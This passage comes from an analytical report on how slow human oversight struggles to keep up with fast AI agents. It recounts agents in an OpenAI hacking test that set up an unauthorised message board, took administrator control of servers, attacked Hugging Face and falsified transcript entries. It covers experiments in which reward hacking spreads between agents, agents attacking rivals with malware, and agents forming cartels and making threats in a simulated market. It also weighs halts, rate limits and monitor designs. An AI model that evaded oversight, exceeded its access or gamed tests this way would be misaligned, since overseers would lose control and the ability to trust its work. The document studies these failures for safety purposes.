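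Rubinstein calls this example paradoxical, and real officials would surely act long before the fiftieth confirmation. The first steps are more realistic, because a regulator unsure whether its counterpart got the warning may well hesitate. *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists with more realistic timing and more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

Overseers can avoid much of this delay by preparing. The regulators' reasoning depends on acting alone losing more than acting together gains, so governments could agree in advance to compensate any country that halts its agents by mistake. They could also rely on a shared clock. Halpern and Moses show that if every message states when it was sent and is certain to arrive within an hour, its contents become common knowledge once that hour is over. The governments could then agree that an alarm sent at ten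 o'clock takes effect everywhere at eleven. If messages may not arrive at all, it is safer to have agents stop at a fixed time unless the governments confirm that they may continue. A lost message could still leave one country's agents running while another's are idle, but an unnecessary halt may do much less harm than a failed response to a real danger.

### How an overseer differs from a slow competitor

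An overseer may be able to limit the speed of the agents it oversees, whereas a shop has to accept its competitor's speed. The closest equivalent to an overseer in online retail is the platform where the shops sell. It can decide how often sellers may change their prices and which pricing software they may use. In their 2025 paper, Brown and MacKay show that this power does not necessarily protect customers. A platform that puts sellers' profits first has an incentive to let some sellers be faster than others, because this weakens competition. A platform that also sells its own goods has an incentive to keep the speed advantage for itself. A government that regulates AI agents while using its own to compete with other countries could have a similar incentive.

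Well-meant rules can also do harm if they slow only some competitors, because the others may gain the kind of advantage that the fast shop had. Brown and MacKay cite research by Byrne and colleagues on a petrol retailer that could no longer quickly observe and answer rivals' prices because of a legal settlement. Byrne and colleagues found that the resulting difference in pricing speed raised prices.

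An overseer with authority over the agents, such as their developer, can also retrain them so that they no longer benefit from misbehaving, which a shop cannot do to its competitor's software. Retraining reduces g instead of increasing L. The developer can also limit the agents' access to money or computers, or replace them. These changes can take weeks and still prevent the next violation, provided that the agents have not reached a point of no return. The developer must also be able to tell whether retraining worked, since an agent may behave well only while it expects someone to check.

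An overseer has these powers only over agents under its authority. A government cannot retrain another country's agents or decide how fast they may act. Without an agreement between the two countries, its position is much closer to that of the slow shop.

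## Whether AI agents check one another in practice

If people are too slow to watch AI agents, they might leave the job to other agents, which are fast enough to step in at once. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest real case in which agents had the chance to do so. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to break in. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave each other messages on a shared server, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

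### Two clocks

The times below come from Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside, and from OpenAI's own technical report. All are in UTC.

| Time | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent starts the main message board | |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face computer | |
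| 12 July, early morning | Agents control machines across several clusters | |
| 13 July | About 1,200 agents have sent over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 have joined the attack | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
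| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI starts stopping the test |
| 20 July | | The two companies connect their investigations |

In the board's first three hours, agents posted a message about every nine seconds. Less than 13 hours after an agent first ran a command at Hugging Face, the agents had administrator-level control across several clusters, or groups of linked computers. OpenAI began to stop its agents just over eight days after that first command, about 15 times as long. Hugging Face responded sooner, cutting the agents off on the Monday after the first command, which came on a Saturday. By then, the agents had already downloaded private data and four private collections of code.

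Volume was a smaller problem than in the Navier–Stokes run, where keeping up with the messages would have taken 512 readers. The agents on this board sent about 63,000 messages in five days, not counting files, or roughly 520 an hour. If each message took a minute to read, nine people reading around the clock could have kept up on average. A minute is probably too little, because the messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that the investigators found hard to interpret. OpenAI could still have afforded enough readers, so the main obstacle was that nobody there seems to have been reading the board.

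Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen a good deal when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Even after the alert on 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin shutting down the test, while agents took control of more of OpenAI's own computers. One of these agents solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

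### Seen in May, understood in July

OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages long before this. The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the server failed, overloaded by the agents' activity. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline and replaced it, which wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again.

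Of the four stages of oversight delay, noticing therefore took about two weeks and understanding took almost eight more. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the start of July that the board existed, or understand why messages between agents mattered. A faster alarm would have helped them little, because they needed someone who knew what the earlier sightings meant and had the authority to act on them.

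This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because an agent that probes computers during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. Stopping the June run would not have been enough either, since the July attack came from new runs on a new server. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents had such a board. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Deleting the messages on the board did not remove the model's habit of writing them.

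A second delay arose between the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents that the company had detected with the help of AI. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day but asked only about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

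For a week, the company under attack did not know where the agents came from, and the company running them did not know that they had attacked anyone. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name by 17 July, asking one more question that day could have saved three days. The agents posted a useful discovery to a shared board within minutes, but their overseers had no equivalent way to share information.

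### Whether any agent objected

Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them went ahead anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it."

At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Neither agent tried to stop the others.

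The agents could restrain each other by announcing a plan on the board and inviting vetoes, a custom they had developed mainly to avoid spoiling each other's work. One agent asked for consent to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But such a check can fail, even among equally fast agents, if the agent being checked sets the deadline and leaves the others too little time to object. An agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds and went ahead when nobody objected.

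In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone. Some posted their concern on the message board instead, and one of these called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in the logs. The lack of a reporting channel cannot be the whole explanation, because these agents had found several routes to the open internet, though perhaps a few would have used a channel if OpenAI had provided one.

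Fear of retaliation does not explain their loyalty either. Agents near the end of their runs had little to fear from the others, yet some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Other agents pressured them to volunteer, but explicit trades were rare. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to the unofficial board.

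The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how readily agents in general would join an attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part on the board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and such agents may have been more receptive to what they read there. OpenAI's figures fit this. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents that never joined probably didn't know about the board, so their absence isn't evidence of restraint.

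The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days when many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went undetected for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of them lied. They also estimate that they had records of only a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity, and that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

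The search may therefore have missed agents that considered raising the alarm. It is less likely to have missed an agent that raised it, because OpenAI or Hugging Face would presumably have received the warning. The questions agreed with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### How cheating spreads through a team

An incident cannot show whether the agents copied each other or would all have cheated anyway. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down each one's design and main measure before running it.

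Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each one.

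| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after a teammate's cheat was accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the first round, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given the same sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

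One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test, which may be why the reviewer's verdict did not stop them.

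Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent.

For the larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. At that pace, it doubles about every two rounds. Under the limit on late corrections given earlier, an overseer who responds in proportion to the last known level of cheating would have to act within about three rounds.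 The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 submissions from the same agents followed the rule.

Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. In one experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. In the networks, warnings held cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. An automatic test can accept a cheat as soon as an agent submits it, so a warning from a person, or from an agent that speaks a round later, will often come too late.

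The agents in Vaid's experiments did no harm to anyone outside the test, and an agent willing to fool a broken test may not be willing to attack a company. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The network result is probably the closest match to the July attack, because nobody with authority had approved what the agents on the message board were doing. Even there, more than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour did not cheat.

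Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, though reporting a faulty test to whoever set the task is easier than stopping a teammate. The result doesn't show that the developer's methods prevent copying in general, because Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

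*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also shows that cheating can spread from small models whose weights anyone can download to stronger commercial models. Systems that divide work among agents can make this worse, because they may send more tasks to agents that cheat, and a cheating solution can survive when the system chooses among several candidates.

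Vaid cites a study of AI research teams by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents told the group about a cheat but had no way to stop it from spreading. In Madison's terms, these agents had the motive to resist but not the means.

### Agents with opposed goals

The hope that many AI systems will be safer than one depends on rivalry, and there was little rivalry among the agents in July. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran one internal OpenAI model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had the same developer and were trying to pass the same test. No agent lost anything when another attacked Hugging Face, so none had a selfish reason to object. The incident is strong evidence against relying on similar agents to check each other, but much weaker evidence about agents that belong to competitors.

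Anderson describes similar behaviour at another company, reported in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code sites to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson concludes that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same, and recommends that the AI systems watching them come from a different family of models.

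Agents with opposed interests can still collude. Anderson also describes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in the simulation. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. How competing agents treat each other may therefore depend as much on their training as on their interests.

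Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of conflicting goals, based on something the company had seen in real use. In a four-hour experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed.

The agents did resist each other. Many tried to shut the others down, and some used increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most likely to resolve conflicts by force and repeatedly locked their rivals out, while Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of cases.

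Neither the fights nor the truces are quite what people hope for from mutual checking. The agents fought over interference with their own tasks, rather than to stop a rival from harming someone else, and their fights could do more damage than the original disagreement. A truce avoids that damage, but only one language could win. Some agents held a tournament to decide, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. Those users had no say in the decision and did not get what they had asked for.

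The most encouraging agents realised that the others were only following different instructions. Some of these agents apologised, removed their malware and asked for a human to step in. Only a person could have resolved the conflict properly, by deciding which language the program should be written in. But the experiment lasted four hours, so a manager who checked once a day would usually have read the request after the experiment had ended.

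## Slowing the agents with halts, batching and speed limits

If people cannot respond faster, one remedy is to slow the agents. In the bidding war over aluminium tubing, a manager who takes 25 hours to respond would have a chance of steadying the price only if each exchange took at least 75 minutes instead of 30 seconds. That delay would be acceptable to a firm that buys tubing once a month, but not to one that uses agents to write software. Most methods therefore slow agents only at certain moments or for certain actions. Financial exchanges have tried several of these methods on trading programs.

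### Market halts and price bands

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger one, because the market did not quite fall the 10 per cent then required. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent. If the S&P 500 falls that far below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it ends for the day.

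The market fell 7 per cent, enough to trigger a halt, on four days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread, but it never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading. That is plausible, but the group was judging its own industry's rule, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The index still closed 12 per cent down on 16 March, so a pause does not prevent a large fall when investors have good reasons to sell.

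After 2010, regulators also introduced price bands, which trigger the five-minute single-share pause that never started in the simulated headline crashes. On 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each.

Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With so many securities paused, dealers could not tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds fell by more than 30 per cent while their holdings fell far less. Pausing one part of a linked system can disturb the parts that are still running. The same could happen if a company halted half the agents in its supply chain.

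Halts can also speed up a fall, because people who expect a halt want to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it fell from 5 to 7 per cent within a minute or two of the pause ending. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who did not sell right after the pause risked being unable to sell that day. Regulators suspended the rule after the second closure.

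Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached their daily limits, mainly when rising. The American working group found no significant rush before the halts of March 2020, when the next threshold was six percentage points away.

### Removing the reward for being first

A halt doesn't remove traders' incentive to be fast. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while five other firms try to buy. Most exchanges handle messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the five cents, even if all six saw the news at the same moment. The dealer will lose most of these races and has to charge every customer slightly more to cover the losses.

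Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed orders, which ordinary trading records leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute, and the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume and cost roughly 50 pence for every £10,000 traded.

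Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading against standing offers by 17 per cent. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, though they extrapolate this figure from one exchange.

In 2013 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed ending the speed race among traders with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect sealed orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fill them at the single price where supply meets demand. Within an interval, it would not matter whose order came first.

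Suppose the five firms in the example can react 10 millionths of a second faster than the dealer. This helps them only if the news comes so late in the interval that their orders arrive before it ends but the dealer's cancellation does not. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens once in 10,000 times. Even then, the five firms' competing bids push the price up to about $10.05, so the dealer loses almost nothing.

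Batching at this pace gives firms less reason to become even faster, but it would not help a human overseer keep up, since nobody can follow ten auctions a second. It would not prevent a stampede either. The language-model agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation sold over four minutes, so collecting their orders every tenth of a second would hardly have slowed them.

Some exchanges have instead adopted speed bumps, which briefly delay incoming messages. The American exchange IEX sends them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Delaying everyone equally does not change who arrives first, but IEX uses the time to update certain standing orders before fast traders can trade against them. Other exchanges delay orders to trade immediately but not cancellations, so the dealer in the example would get a head start.

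The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of this kind in 2015. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that it helped dealers on Alpha but made trading more expensive elsewhere, while economists at the Bank of Canada found no effect on costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that exchanges may design speed bumps to maximise their own profits, which may not end the race. According to Aquilina and colleagues, regulators have had to rule on several speed bumps but have not broadly agreed on what the rules should be.

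### Four limits for AI agents

The framework by Reid and colleagues includes versions of four limits that could apply to AI agents.

| Limit | What triggers it | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | An agent uses up its messages or actions for the hour | Trouble that needs many quick exchanges | Agents do more with each message or find another channel |
| Waiting period | An agent tries to do something irreversible | Harm that a person would have prevented | Nobody checks during the wait |
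| Cap on group size | Too many agents run or connect at once | Spread and coordination on a large scale | One owner runs several groups under different names |
| Automatic halt | Spending, errors or another total crosses a limit | Runaway growth | The harm never shows up in the chosen total |

A rate limit gives people more time, but trouble still grows just as much with each exchange. In Vaid's networks, an overseer had about three rounds to correct the cheating. That would be about three minutes if each round took a minute, or three hours if each took an hour.

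The limit also has to cover unofficial messages. The agents in the July incident used a message board that nobody had authorised, so a limit on approved channels would not have slowed them. Reid and colleagues suggest firm caps on how often an agent can act or use its tools, and on the total resources it can consume. They would also tie the agents' pace to the reviewers' workload. If the workload exceeds a set level, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. For example, if reviewers can check 60 actions an hour, the agents can take only 60 actions that need approval each hour, so no backlog builds up.

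A waiting period protects people only if it is longer than the oversight delay. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent allowed to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the owner cancel the deal. For the manager who reads reports at nine every morning, a one-hour period would usually be too short.

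Deciding which actions should have to wait can be hard. Copying a private file looks like ordinary reading, but the victim cannot undo the disclosure once an intruder has the contents. If every action that looks like this has to wait, agents lose much of their usefulness.

Waiting periods can also make herd behaviour worse. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest provider, which then raises its prices, so they all switch again. They suggest a compulsory delay between each decision and the resulting transaction to dampen this cycle. But if thousands of agents choose the same insurer on Monday and the switches take effect on Thursday, the insurer may not see the rush until it is too late to discourage anyone by raising its price.

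Letting agents cancel during the wait, or giving them waits of different lengths, would help. Wang and Saxena's simulation offers some support for varying the waits, since its 400 agents crashed the market far less often when their decision intervals differed.

In the same simulation, 200 DeepSeek agents usually crashed the market and 100 hardly ever did, which suggests that group size matters. But a cap of 100 agents per company would not have prevented the crashes, because two companies could have run 100 each. The cap has to cover all the agents in the market combined, and someone has to count them, which is difficult when one owner can register many identities. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

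Tom Davenport goes further and proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. A ban would be simpler to explain than technical limits, and it would reduce the number of agents that could join an attack like the one in July. But unless it made exceptions, it would also outlaw the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Lawmakers would also have to define a swarm and decide whether the definition covers agents like the simulated traders, which belonged to no organised group but crashed the market because they reacted alike to one headline.

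An automatic halt should work whatever the model decides, because a model that is causing harm may wrongly conclude that the halt does not apply. The harness can refuse to run further commands, or the platform can cancel the agent's passwords. This control has to run on a computer the agents cannot take over. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared server in early July, so a halt run from that server might have failed. A halt also has to reach any agents that the halted agent started. Reid and colleagues recommend that supervising agents pass on the order to stop, and that every agent shut down after a fixed time in case the order never arrives.

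### Who can impose the limits

A company that runs all the agents in a system can impose all four limits itself. When several organisations share a platform, each can restrain only its own agents. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail because an organisation whose agents use a shared resource sparingly will lose out to those whose agents take as much as they can. The platform's operator can avoid this by enforcing quotas, cooling-off periods and halts for everyone.

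On the open internet, no single operator can stop trouble that spreads from one platform to another. Reid and colleagues point out that operators have no forum in which to agree on a joint halt and no clear legal protection if they carry one out. An operator that stopped thousands of legitimate businesses along with the dangerous agents might have to pay for their losses. Reid and colleagues argue that building shared halts now is cheaper than adding them once many agents are running. Until shared halts exist, an organisation can limit its own agents and let them deal with other agents only on platforms it trusts.

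### Why a firm rarely slows down alone

Suppose two firms sell the same service and each decides whether to run its agents fast or slow. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B runs slow | B runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| A runs slow | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A runs fast | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

A and B each earn 2 more by running fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore run fast and earn 5 each. If both ran slow, they would earn 8 each, because they would spend less on speed and have fewer costly accidents. But if A slows down alone, it loses 2 and B gains 5. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race among trading firms as the same kind of dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losing money to faster rivals, and they all end up bearing the cost.

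Firms do sometimes slow down after a scare. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of frontier models after the July incident while it strengthened its safeguards. The slowdown applied to developing new models, not to how fast its agents act, and it does not show that a firm would accept a lasting disadvantage.

Two firms that expect to compete for a long time could keep each other slow by threatening to speed up. By the reaction-lag formula, the threat works if

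e^(−rD) ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

If the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, each could take about nine years to notice that the other had broken the agreement, and the threat of a response would still deter both from breaking it. If they expect the market to be decided soon and discount at 200 per cent a year, they have to notice and respond within five and a half months. A third firm outside the agreement could also take customers from both.

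These calculations assume that both firms are better off when both are slow, but speed may mostly harm people outside the firms. If each firm earned only 4 when both were slow, neither would want an agreement, and only an outside authority would have reason to impose one.

A shared limit is easiest to enforce where all the agents must go through one venue. An exchange that fills orders in batches does not need to check how fast anyone's computers are, because an order gains nothing by arriving early in the interval. Elsewhere, an inspector has to check that firms comply. An agent that answers in two seconds is clearly breaking a one-minute limit. But a firm could also have its own agents send each other thousands of messages during that minute and then give a single answer at the end. To detect this, an inspector would need access to the firm's records or computers.

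Liability can make up for imperfect inspection. In the example, running fast is worth an extra $2 million a year. If an inspector has a 25 per cent chance of catching the firm each year, a fine of more than $8 million removes the advantage. A fine will not deter a firm that is beyond the reach of the courts or would go bankrupt before paying. Liability also does not work between rival states, which share no venue for their cyber operations and would rarely let each other inspect them.

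### What slowing down can cost

A halt can leave a transaction half finished. If a hospital's agent has cancelled one delivery of a drug but has not yet ordered the replacement, stopping the agent leaves the hospital with neither. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state does not help if the supplier has already sold the first delivery to someone else. In financial markets, a halt can also spread a fall in prices, because investors who cannot sell the halted share may sell other assets to raise cash.

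Limits can also hold back defenders more than attackers, who may ignore them. In the earlier example, a takeover needs five times as many steps as the defence against it. It would succeed if a speed limit made law-abiding defenders ten times slower than the attacker. The law could exempt actions that only close off an organisation's own systems, since these threaten nobody else, but still apply the limit to counterattacks.

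Finally, someone may trigger a halt on purpose. A seller that is about to lose a large order to a competitor's agent could flood the marketplace with messages to force a pause. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't exploit them, but a determined agent can find them by testing. If there are 1,000 possible thresholds and each test shows whether the real one is higher or lower, ten tests are enough. The operator could change the threshold at random, or pause only the accounts behind the unusual activity. Pausing only some accounts affects fewer innocent users, but as the price bands showed in August 2015, it can disrupt the accounts still running.

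## Faster oversight through AI watchers and quicker human response

Overseers can also try to respond faster rather than slow the agents down. Most plans for this rely on AI watchers, which monitor other agents. A watcher reads everything as it happens, acts immediately within limits people set in advance, and passes selected cases to a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review.

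People then make fewer but more important decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, nobody can approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the next action is, and loosening these requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

### Which delays a watcher shortens

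Suppose the bicycle firm adds a watcher that may block any bid more than 20 per cent above list price and must then message the manager. In the bidding war, it would block the fourth 5 per cent increase, two minutes after the start.

A simple spending limit could do the same. A watcher is more useful against collusion that crosses no limit, like the back-and-forth pallet sales. If it reads every trade, it could notice that the firm has bought the same pallet 40 times that morning. Whether it treats this as a problem depends on its instructions and judgement.

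If the watcher can only send messages and the manager reads them at once, the oversight delay falls from 25 hours to about one and the speed gap falls from 3,000 to 120, entirely because the manager notices the problem sooner. The manager still needs that hour to understand, decide and act, and by then the price would be about 350 times its starting level. The watcher therefore has to be able to act by itself against a disturbance this fast.

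A watcher can also help a manager understand what happened faster by summarising it. But a manager who relies on a two-line summary knows only what it includes, and will choose the wrong remedy if the watcher left out the trade that mattered.

### AI watchers and the July attack

AI helped Hugging Face notice and understand the July attack. A language model sorts through the constant stream of signals from the company's security systems, most of them harmless, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. At a minute per event, one person would have needed about seven 40-hour weeks to go through them. Hugging Face estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

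Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

This is one company's account of its own response, and nobody knows how its staff would have done without AI. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Some of the delay may therefore have come after its software detected something.

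OpenAI's alarms in June and July came from conventional security tools that detected unusual activity on its systems. The company has since expanded its use of monitors that check agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The table separates what OpenAI described in its technical report as existing practice from what it only promised.

| Measure | Status | Stage it shortens |
|---|---|---|
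| Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions | Running in training and tests of frontier models; covering all work that involves tools is a goal | Noticing |
| Notifying staff within 30 minutes of detection | Goal | Noticing |
| Paging staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | Existing practice | Noticing |
| Pausing the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff who are paged | Deciding |
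| Tools to halt all tests of a given type | In development | Acting |
| Ending a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development | Deciding and acting |

If OpenAI meets both half-hour targets, it will pause dangerous activity within about an hour of detecting it, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. In an hour, the agents could still post 400 messages at the pace of the message board's first three hours.

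OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a new kind of incident. An earlier page might not have prevented the breach, since on-call staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

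The new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitors, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

### Watchers that make the same mistakes

An AI watcher fast enough to keep up with AI agents is itself too fast for people to follow. If it overlooks something or sides with the agents it watches, no person will find out in time. Safety then depends on how independent the watcher is of those agents. This is a practical concern because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical.

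Using several watchers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose that each of three watchers misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

of the time. If they are identical copies, they still miss 10 per cent. Real watchers will probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each watcher's misses are actions that would fool any model, the three together miss just over 5 per cent, and adding 30 more would hardly change that.

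Models seem to share blind spots. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2 per cent. An overseer who compares watchers two at a time could therefore underestimate how often they will all fail together. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong official answers, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

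Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to monitoring. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

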